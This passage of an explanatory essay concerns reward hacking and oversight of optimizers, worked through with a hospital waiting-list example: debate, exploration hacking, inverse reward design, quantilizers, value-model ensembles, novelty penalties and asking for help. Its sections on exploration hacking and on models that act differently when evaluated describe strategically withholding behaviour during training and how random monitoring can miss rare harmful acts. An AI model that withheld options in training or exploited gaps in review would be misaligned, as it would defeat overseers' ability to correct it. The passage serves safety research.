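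Developers can ask a copy of the system to criticize the plan. The copy has the same knowledge as the proposer, so it is well placed to notice that the drug leaves the disease untreated. It also gets more capable whenever the proposer does, so it avoids the disadvantage of the weaker searchers that Panfilov and colleagues studied.

Debate is a proposal for training such critics. Copies of a system criticize each other's answers, and a person decides which has made the better case. The hope is that people can check an objection they could never have found. For example, a doctor may not be able to predict a drug's effects from its chemical structure, but if the critic says that the drug suppresses pain without affecting the tumour, the doctor can ask for a scan. The proposer can also challenge the critic's claims, which makes it harder to win with an invented objection.

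Debate still depends on what people can check. If both sides support their claims with calculations that nobody at the hospital can follow, the doctors may choose the more persuasive side. Copies of the system may also share a blind spot, especially if they learned from the same value model. For example, a critic trained to find whatever lowers the score would object to a plan that lengthens the list and overlook one that harms patients. People would have to correct this by judging whether objections are sound.

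A critic must also produce the best objections it can. Jang, Falck and colleagues (2026) point out in *Exploration Hacking* that debate relies on reinforcement learning to train the critics. A safety argument based on debate could therefore fail if a model steered its own training so that it never learned to make the strongest criticisms. The same risk applies to the proposer.

### Options that the system withholds

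Reinforcement learning can only reinforce behaviour that the system tries. Jang and colleagues define exploration hacking as strategically changing what one tries during training to influence the result. This requires that the system almost never produces the relevant behaviour in training but could produce it, for example in response to a slightly different request.

Exploration hacking would undermine the on-policy loop. If the hospital's optimizer never proposed removing patients during training, doctors would have no chance to reject the idea and the value model would not learn that it is bad. If the optimizer avoided every high-scoring option, its reward would stay flat and developers would probably notice. They would be less likely to notice if it proposed excellent clinics, earned a rising reward and withheld only the removal plan.

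To test whether such resistance is possible, Jang and colleagues trained language models to underperform deliberately on certain biosecurity or AI research tasks, then tried to restore the models' performance with reinforcement learning. Some of the models resisted this training while continuing to do well on related tasks. The researchers had taught them to resist, so the experiment doesn't show that ordinary training produces models that will.

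The researchers also examined current frontier models without this training. When these models had enough information about their situation, they sometimes reasoned explicitly about limiting their exploration. They did so more often when they picked up the information from their surroundings than when it was in their instructions. The researchers concluded that the models were limited mainly by a weak tendency to act on such a strategy, rather than by their ability to devise one.

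This objection has several replies. Monitoring the deliberately resistant models' written reasoning or actions could expose them, as could adding random noise to their parameters. Training on harmless examples of good performance also restored the hidden abilities quickly. Jang and colleagues conclude that simple forms of exploration hacking are detectable. Training on examples is less useful for a capability gap, though, because developers cannot write examples of an option that only the optimizer can find.

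Incentives provide some protection too. A system that only seeks a high score has an incentive to propose the removal plan during training, because the plan scores 9.5. It would withhold the plan only if it had a goal beyond its current score, such as using the plan later. Ordinary reward hacking therefore tends to show up in the loop. A best-of-N search over a fixed generator is even safer because the selection program can't withhold a plan, although the generator might.

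### Asking and acting

A system may also propose one plan when asked and follow another when it acts. Jang and colleagues cite evidence that frontier models can recognize when they are being evaluated, and a model that recognizes a request for scenarios could answer with harmless ones.

The best reply is to have people judge the optimizer's actual plans instead of asking it separately for scenarios. The hospital's optimizer would write its plan, and the software would hold that plan until people had judged it. A simpler program would then carry out exactly what they approved, so a harmless proposal would lead to a harmless action.

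This works less well when a plan leaves decisions for later. "Update the waiting list in line with the regulations" sounds reasonable but allows the system to remove 9,500 patients. A more detailed plan would fix this, but a long task can involve thousands of decisions that depend on events along the way, and people cannot approve each one in advance.

The agents in the game experiments had the same freedom. In the work by Christiano and colleagues, people gave feedback on less than 1% of the interactions. Random selection helps because a system that cannot tell which actions people will see has to behave well in all of them to avoid discovery. Ibarz and colleagues chose their clips at random. Random checks are good at catching frequent misconduct but not single acts. If people review a random 1% of a system's actions, they have a 1% chance of seeing the one action that deletes the list.

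### Proposals that people misjudge

Once the system reveals its options, the loop depends on people judging them correctly. The game experiments suggest that this is difficult even with simple material. Ibarz and colleagues compared human judges with a program that always preferred the clip with the higher game score. Human judgements led to better play in one game and clearly worse play in three. The judges were supposed to consider only the visible outcome, but they often favoured clips in which the agent seemed to be heading in a promising direction. Some agents then got stuck repeating the promising behaviour without achieving anything.

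Those judges could understand everything on the screen. People judging a new drug or a financial plan from a much stronger system would have a harder task, like the Go players who thought AlphaGo's move 37 was an error. More rounds would not fix a consistent misunderstanding, because the judges would make the same mistake in each one.

The loop can even select for such mistakes. Each time doctors recognize and reject a bad plan, the value model learns to score it lower, and the optimizer moves on to other plans. The plans that remain are increasingly those whose harm doctors cannot see. Suppose doctors wrongly approve 5% of bad plans and their mistakes are independent. If the optimizer shows them 20 bad plans in turn, there is a 64% chance that they approve at least one. If the search stops at the first approval, the hospital adopts that bad plan.

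People can judge better with more context. Christiano and colleagues found that longer clips gave more useful information per comparison, and they suspect that confusing short clips were one reason their agent never got past the first level of the game Q*bert with human feedback. The hospital could likewise show doctors the forecast consequences over several years, along with a critic's objections.

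Judges also need a way to say that they do not understand. Both game experiments let people mark two clips as impossible to compare, but the researchers then discarded those pairs. This is harmless when the clips are just dull. But at the hospital, discarding every comparison with the symptom drug would leave the drug's score at 9.5, so the optimizer would keep proposing it. The value model has to treat a judge's confusion as information, for instance as a reason to withhold a high score.

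The studies by Wolf, Ackermann, Shi and Huang and their colleagues provide little evidence about how often people misjudge a stronger system's proposals, because they all rely mainly on AI judges. They measure how well a value model can keep up with a system when the judgements are right by definition or come from another model.

### A new optimizer after every update

Refitting the value model changes which options score highest, and further training then changes the system. Developers would therefore deploy a different system from the one whose proposals people judged, and the new system could have found another exploit during that training.

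Wolf and colleagues considered whether repeated rounds would solve the problem, postpone it, or produce an endless cycle of different exploits. Their gap shrank over four rounds without closing, which is encouraging but inconclusive. The KataGo experiments give a reason for caution, because nine rounds of attack and defence did not fully protect KataGo from a newly trained adversary. A developer could run a similar test by training a system from scratch against the final value model, as Ibarz and colleagues did, and having people judge what it finds.

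The developer can also end the loop with human judgements instead of training. After the last round, it freezes the system, draws a large new sample of proposals, and deploys the system unchanged only if people approve every proposal. The sample and the deployed system's choices come from the same distribution, so the density ratio is 1. By Hubinger's formula for untested uses, 10,000 approved proposals would leave about a 1% chance of at least one failure in the next 100 uses.

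This assurance depends on conditions staying the same as in the test. If the hospital tests single proposals but later picks the highest-scoring of 1,000, the density ratio can rise to 1,000. New kinds of request or new software tools can also give the frozen system options it lacked during the test. If people reject even one proposal, the developer has to retrain the system and restart the final check with a new sample.

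### Options that cannot be tried even once

An agent in an Atari game discovers a loophole by using it. People have to see the agent exploit the loophole, perhaps many times, before the value model learns that it is bad. A lost game does no damage, but the hospital could not learn this way that a drug is fatal or that deleting records leaves patients untreated.

Developers can run the loop on written plans or in a simulator, so that people judge a plan before anyone acts on it. Their judgements then depend on how well the plan's effects have been forecast. If neither the optimizer nor its critic knows about a drug's side effect, people will approve the drug in good faith, and the value model will learn from their approval to overvalue it. Even a very capable system cannot always predict the effects of something new without trying it.

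Sometimes a small trial can supply the missing knowledge. The hospital could give the drug to ten volunteers and monitor them closely, or test a new booking rule in one department for a week. But some plans can't be tested on a small scale. If the optimizer proposes selling the hospital's only building to pay for treatment elsewhere, the hospital can't test the plan without selling the building, which it may be unable to buy back.

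## Acting on options nobody anticipated

A hospital that cannot test the sale of its building can still decide beforehand how its optimizer should handle plans unlike any that people have judged. The optimizer could treat its score as reliable only in familiar situations, stop short of the highest-scoring plan, lower the scores of plans that several value models score differently, or ask people before acting. These methods don't require anyone to think of the sale in advance, but they do require developers to know other things.

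### Treating the reward as evidence

*Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) starts from the idea that a reward reflects what its designer wants only in the situations the designer considered. In the paper's example, an engineer called Alice writes a reward for a robot that has to reach a pot of gold. She expects only dirt paths and grass, so her reward doesn't cover the lava that the robot then comes across.

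Suppose a robot loses one point for each step. The direct route takes six steps, two of them through lava, and a detour takes ten. Alice's reward has no penalty for lava, so the direct route earns −6 and the detour −10. A robot that takes the reward literally will choose the direct route.

Inverse reward design considers which other rewards Alice could have meant. Her test map had no lava, so a reward with a large penalty or a large bonus for lava would have produced the same behaviour there as the one she wrote. The robot therefore treats all of these rewards as equally likely.

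| Points for each lava square | Direct route | Detour |
|---|---|---|
| +10 | 14 | −10 |
| 0 | −6 | −10 |
| −10 | −26 | −10 |

A robot that is uncertain about the reward but maximizes the average would still take the direct route, because its average of −6 over the three rewards is better than the detour's −10. The researchers therefore have the robot choose the route with the best worst case. That is the detour, whose worst case is −10, compared with −26 for the direct route.

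More generally, the method assumes that a designer tends to choose a reward that leads to good behaviour in the environment the designer has in mind:

P(proxy reward | true reward) ∝ exp( β · E[true reward of the behaviour that the proxy produces there] )

Here β measures the designer's skill. Bayes' rule then gives the probability of each possible true reward, given the proxy the designer wrote.

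Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested the method on small grid maps. The design map was 70% dirt and 30% grass, and 5% of the test map was lava. Their robot entered the lava much less often than one that took the reward literally. In a harder version, the robot received 50 numbers for each square and had no label for lava. The researchers fitted the proxy reward to 1,000 examples of grass, dirt and target squares, which resembles training a value model on scenarios with a gap in them. The robot still mostly avoided lava. It did worse when a classifier first sorted every square into one of the three familiar types. Using the classifier's output instead of the original numbers made it harder to find a reward that matched the intended behaviour and to judge how uncertain to be about it.

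A score based on list length and a score based on patients' health fit the hospital's 1,000 plans equally well. A planner that rates each plan by the lower of its two scores would give the removal plan −3 and the weekend clinics 4, so it would choose the clinics.

This works only if patients' health is among the features that the possible rewards can use. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues say their method cannot perform well unless the set of possible rewards includes a reasonable approximation of the true one. For instance, if the robot saw each square only as a mixture of red, green and blue, probably no weighted sum of the three colours would capture what Alice wants. *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018) also states that the method takes as known which proxy rewards the designer could have chosen and what behaviour each would produce.

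The scores also need a common zero, which training on comparisons doesn't provide. If every health score were 100 points higher, the lower score would always be the one based on the list, and the removal plan would win by 9.5 to 4. The hospital could fix this by giving its current plan zero points under both scores. In the grid maps, the best reference point was the average of what the robot encountered on the design map. A robot that uses its starting position as zero tends to stay there when it is very uncertain.

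The main drawback is that the robot avoids good surprises as well as bad ones. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of an unexpected giant pot of gold. They expect the robot will need to ask the designer follow-up questions about rewards it can't tell apart.

### Stopping short of the highest score

A quantilizer limits the search itself. Jessica Taylor proposed it while at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an AI alignment nonprofit. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) describes a quantilizer as starting from a trusted distribution of actions, such as what people would probably do, ranking the actions by score, and picking one at random from the top fraction q. With q = 1%, the hospital could draw 10,000 plans from its assistant and pick one at random from the 100 with the highest scores.

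This makes any plan at most 1/q times as likely as it was under the trusted distribution, which is the density-ratio limit again. The expected harm is therefore at most 1/q times what it would be if the hospital used a random plan from the assistant, or 100 times for q = 1%.

Suppose the value model overrates only the removal plan, which scores 9.5 but has a true reward of −3. The assistant writes this plan once in 10,000 attempts, so the model overestimates reward by an average of 12.5/10,000 = 0.00125 points per plan. The clinics make up a tenth of the assistant's plans and fill almost all of the top 1%, so the quantilizer chooses them 99% of the time and the removal plan 1% of the time. The average overestimate for the quantilizer's choices is therefore 0.125 points, exactly 100 times the average for the assistant's plans, and their expected true reward is about 3.9. A search for the best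 of 10,000 plans chooses the removal plan 63% of the time and has an expected true reward of about −0.4.

The quantilizer does this well because good plans are common in the example. If the assistant wrote an excellent plan only once in 10,000 attempts, the quantilizer would choose that plan only 1% of the time too, because the rule can't distinguish a rare success from a rare disaster. When scores follow a normal distribution, the top 1% of plans average about 2.7 standard deviations above an ordinary plan, compared with almost 3.9 for the best of 10,000. Best-of-100 has the same limit of 100 on the density ratio but averages only 2.5. This fits Taylor's result, which MIRI reports, that quantilizers are optimal among strategies with the same limit on harm.

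Robot experiments show a similar drawback to searching less aggressively. *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) drew 75 candidate actions and spread the choice over several high-scoring ones instead of always taking the top one. Without selection, the robot completed 43.8% of its tasks safely. Some settings raised this by 8 to 9 percentage points, but spreading the choice very widely lost most of the gain.

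Developers could more easily choose how hard to search if they knew how much search maximizes the true reward. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) calls this point the hacking threshold and shows that, under certain conditions, the true reward has only one peak, which makes the threshold easier to locate. However, developers still need some measurements of true reward to find it. They can use a quantilizer without such measurements, provided that the trusted distribution is in fact trustworthy.

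### When the trusted distribution is not safe enough

The factor of 100 multiplies the harm already expected from the trusted distribution. If 1% of the assistant's ordinary plans were seriously harmful and scored well, a quantilizer with q = 1% could choose a harmful plan every time.

The distribution may be safe only in ordinary conditions. Developers would probably have to train a model to imitate trusted people, and *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) analyses what happens when an optimizer has to stay close to such an imitator. In an unprecedented situation, a careful imitator has to assign some probability to many actions that the people would never take, because it has too little data to rule them out. The optimizer can then make those actions more likely. The paper proves that after a simple unprecedented event, an agent can follow a nearly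 reward-maximizing policy while its KL divergence from the imitator stays small. More training data helps only by making simple unprecedented events rarer, which happens extremely slowly.

The theorem concerns KL penalties, but a quantilizer depends on its starting distribution in a similar way. Suppose the hospital's managers would never delete patients who don't answer a letter. On an ordinary day, a model imitating them might propose this once in 10,000 attempts. After a cyberattack wipes half the booking system, the model has no example to follow and might propose it once in 100 attempts. A quantilizer with q = 1% could then choose it every time.

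Cohen and colleagues also trained a language model with reinforcement learning while keeping it close to Mixtral-8x7B. Mixtral gives simple behaviour some probability, and the trained model exploited this. They describe the result as bad but not catastrophic, and don't claim that current systems are capable enough to show the full failure.

Repeated choices weaken the guarantee as well. If a quantilizer makes two separate decisions with q = 1%, a pair of actions can become 100 × 100 = 10,000 times as likely as before. For example, one department could stop sending reminder letters while another closes the records of patients who don't reply. Each decision might do little harm alone, but together they would remove many patients. Choosing a complete plan for each year avoids this multiplication, but then the system can't respond freely to events during the year.

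Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, points out that the guarantee also requires an upper limit on how much better an option can be than its score suggests. Suppose half of all ordinary plans do 10 points of hidden good and the other half 10 points of hidden harm. These effects average to zero, but the top 1% of plans by score could all come from the harmful half. Without that limit, only directly imitating the trusted distribution has a guarantee.

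Carey compared quantilizers with imitators and ordinary optimizers in three tasks with flawed rewards. In one, a simulated hopping robot was rewarded for how far it leaned forward, and the optimizer learned to lean until it fell over. Quantilizers trained on the highest-scoring human demonstrations beat the optimizer in all three tasks. With q = 1%, the quantilizer also clearly beat the imitator at hopping, but quantilizers did somewhat worse than imitation in a driving task and a pinball game. Pinball was the only task that met the upper-limit condition, so the theory poorly predicted where quantilizers would work best. One possible reason is that the trained systems only approximated true quantilizers.

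### Marking down disagreement

An optimizer can keep searching hard if its scores are lowered where they are less reliable. A common approach is to train several value models, called an ensemble, and treat their disagreement as a warning. Suppose the hospital has five value models. All five give the weekend clinics 4 points. Those that learned to score the list give the removal plan 9.5, while any that learned to score patients' health give it −3.

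| How to combine the five scores | Clinics | Removal plan, if four models score the list | Removal plan, if all five score the list |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average | 4 | 7 | 9.5 |
| Average minus standard deviation | 4 | 2 | 9.5 |
| Lowest | 4 | −3 | 9.5 |

When one model scores health, the removal plan still ranks first under the average, but the clinics rank first under both pessimistic rules. The removal plan ranks first under every rule when all five models score the list.

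Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, show that such rules are versions of one formula:

pessimistic score = −β log E[ exp(−r/β) ]

The expectation is over the scores r that the models give to one option. As β becomes very large, the result approaches the average score, and as β approaches zero, it approaches the lowest. Keeping only the first terms of the formula's expansion gives a penalty for the variance of the scores. Choosing a rule therefore means deciding how cautious to be and what distribution to assume for the scores, but it doesn't add a model whose scores account for health.

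Models trained on the same scenarios can easily share this kind of error. Training five models on the hospital's 1,000 plans in different orders, or on different subsets of them, gives none of them evidence that the right measure is health rather than list length. If the simpler rule is easier to learn, all five may learn it.

*Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (Afrin and Shihab, 2026) proves that developers cannot detect the mistake from the scores alone. If every model gives the removal plan 9.5, the plan might be worth 9.5, or it might be worth −3 and every model might be overrating it by 12.5. The scores and the disagreement between models are the same in both cases. Developers need additional assumptions or outside evidence, such as a patient's medical results, to tell the cases apart.

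Shared errors also limit what extra models can add. If J models have equally large errors with an average correlation of ρ, their average is as reliable as that of

J / (1 + (J − 1)ρ)

independent models. With ρ = 0.5, four models are worth 1.6 independent ones, and even 100 are worth slightly less than two. In one test with real value models, Afrin and Shihab estimated that a group of four was worth about 1.5.

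They then tested five value models on school mathematics problems whose answers a program could check. A small language model wrote 32 answers to each problem, and the value models chose one. Averaging all five scores gave a correct choice on 10.0% of the problems, 2.8 percentage points better than a typical single model. Using the lowest score or penalizing disagreement gave 10.8%, too small an improvement to distinguish from chance with 120 test problems. Combining the models reduced overestimation of the chosen answer more clearly than it improved the answers. The language model rarely solved these problems, so the result might not apply to stronger systems.

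Bukharin and colleagues likewise report that, in earlier research, ensembles slowed reward hacking but didn't prevent it. In their own experiments, training with Adv-RM was more stable than averaging value models or penalizing disagreement. They found that disagreement hardly tracks quality among ordinary answers, so the penalty is least useful there. Afrin and Shihab cite earlier work which found that ensembles do better when their members already differ before they learn from human comparisons. The hospital could therefore build its ensemble from language models with different training, or give one model scenarios from another hospital where short lists and good health don't go together.

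### Penalizing novelty directly

Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, use a method that doesn't require value models to disagree. They train a small network to predict a value model's internal features for typical answers. The network predicts these features poorly for unusual answers, so they subtract its error from each answer's score. This could penalize the removal plan even if every value model overrates it, because a list of only 500 names looks unlike any of the 1,000 plans.

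On a set of school mathematics problems, the accuracy of plain best-of-N peaked at 79.3% but fell to 71.5% at N = 512. With the novelty penalty, accuracy at N = 512 was 81.1%. Yu and colleagues argue that limits on the whole distribution are too cautious because they hold back every unusual answer, whether or not the value model is likely to be wrong about it.

The choice of features made a large difference. When the small network predicted features from a random network instead of the value model, accuracy at N = 512 never exceeded 74.9%. On difficult reasoning tasks unlike those used to train the penalty, choosing answers with the value model alone gave 1.7% accuracy at N = 512. Adding the penalty raised accuracy to 11.0%, and using only the penalty, which meant ignoring the value model and choosing the most typical answer, raised it to 22.1%.

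A policy of choosing typical answers limits a system that is supposed to find better plans. A treatment that really cured 9,500 patients would leave the list just as short as the removal plan would, and could lose just as many points.

*Pessimism's Paradox* (2026) reports that training a reasoning model more conservatively on fixed data can increase reward hacking once the model starts learning from new attempts, when the hacking comes from answers outside the familiar range. This contradicts developers' usual assumption that a model kept close to its starting point will be safer afterwards. A pessimistic score therefore has to remain in use for as long as the optimizer keeps searching.

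### Stopping to ask

A person reviewing an unfamiliar plan may recognize that it is good, which a penalty can't do. *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (2024) argues that learning by trial and error works only if no error is irreparable, so an agent that could cause permanent harm needs someone to consult before it acts.

*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (2025) describes an agent that measures how far its situation is from those it has experienced. It uses what it has learned when the distance is small and otherwise asks a mentor, who guides it away from dangerous actions so that it never has to try them. Under standard assumptions, the agent eventually does almost as well as the mentor and needs less and less help. Cohen and colleagues recommend a related design in which the imitator asks for help when it is uncertain, instead of giving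 some probability to everything it cannot rule out. In theory this removes the weakness they found, but the exact method takes too much computation to run, so they could not test it.

The guarantee of doing almost as well as a mentor is reassuring only if the mentor knows how to avoid disaster. A doctor may not know whether a new drug is safe, and people misjudge unfamiliar proposals. The system also needs something safe to do while it waits for an answer. A week's delay is acceptable for a waiting-list plan but not for a decision about a bleeding patient.

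Answering the system's questions also takes doctors' time. If the hospital's system makes 5,000 decisions a day and 2% look unfamiliar, it would ask 100 questions a day. At ten minutes each, these would take nearly 17 hours of doctors' time, and busy doctors might start approving decisions without reading them. Raising the threshold so that only 0.1% count as unfamiliar would cut this to five questions a day, but the most dangerous decision might be among the 95 that the system no longer asks about.

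The number of questions should fall as the system gains experience, but how quickly depends on how it measures similarity between plans. Three features with ten levels each allow 1,000 combinations, while ten such features allow 10 billion, so nearly every plan is new in some way. To ask only when it matters, the system has to ignore most of those differences.

A useful measure of novelty also has to detect the differences that matter. A plan to repaint the wards in an unusual colour could be very different from every earlier plan and still be harmless, while a plan to close 9,500 records could differ from routine maintenance by a single number. The measure should give a lot of weight to whether patients lose access to treatment and very little to paint. Developers have to know that a change in treatment matters, but not whether it is good or bad, because people can decide that when asked.

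A strong optimizer may also find harmful plans that look familiar. It could close 50 records a day, each batch much like one that a doctor approved, and remove all 9,500 patients in 190 days. To catch this, the system would have to compare both each day's decision and the total effect with past experience.

### What developers have to know in advance

| Method | What developers need beforehand | What happens to an excellent new treatment |
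|---|---|---|
| Inverse reward design | The situations behind the reward, and a set of possible rewards that includes roughly the right one | The planner avoids it if any likely reward makes it look bad |
| Quantilizer | A distribution of plans that rarely causes serious harm, even in new conditions | The quantilizer chooses it at most 1/q times as often as the trusted distribution would |
| Penalty for disagreement | Value models that make different mistakes | It loses points if the models disagree |
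| Asking people | A measure of novelty that reflects what people care about, a competent judge and a safe way to wait | People can approve it, after a delay |

The quantilizer needs the least knowledge of people's values, because the trusted distribution already reflects them. Its main requirement is also the easiest to check. If people examine 30,000 of the assistant's plans and find no serious harm, the hospital can be about 95% confident that fewer than one in 10,000 plans are seriously harmful. With q = 1%, the chance of choosing such a plan would then be below 1%, as long as conditions stay the same and people can recognize serious harm. Inverse reward design requires much more knowledge of what people might value, but it can use a good plan that nobody has proposed if every likely reward favours it.

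The hospital could also combine the methods. A quantilizer with q = 1% would choose the removal plan once in 100 decisions. A rule that sends plans to the doctors when the five value models strongly disagree would then stop it if even one model scored patients' health. If all five scored the list, the 1% chance would remain unless a separate novelty test flagged the removal of 9,500 people.
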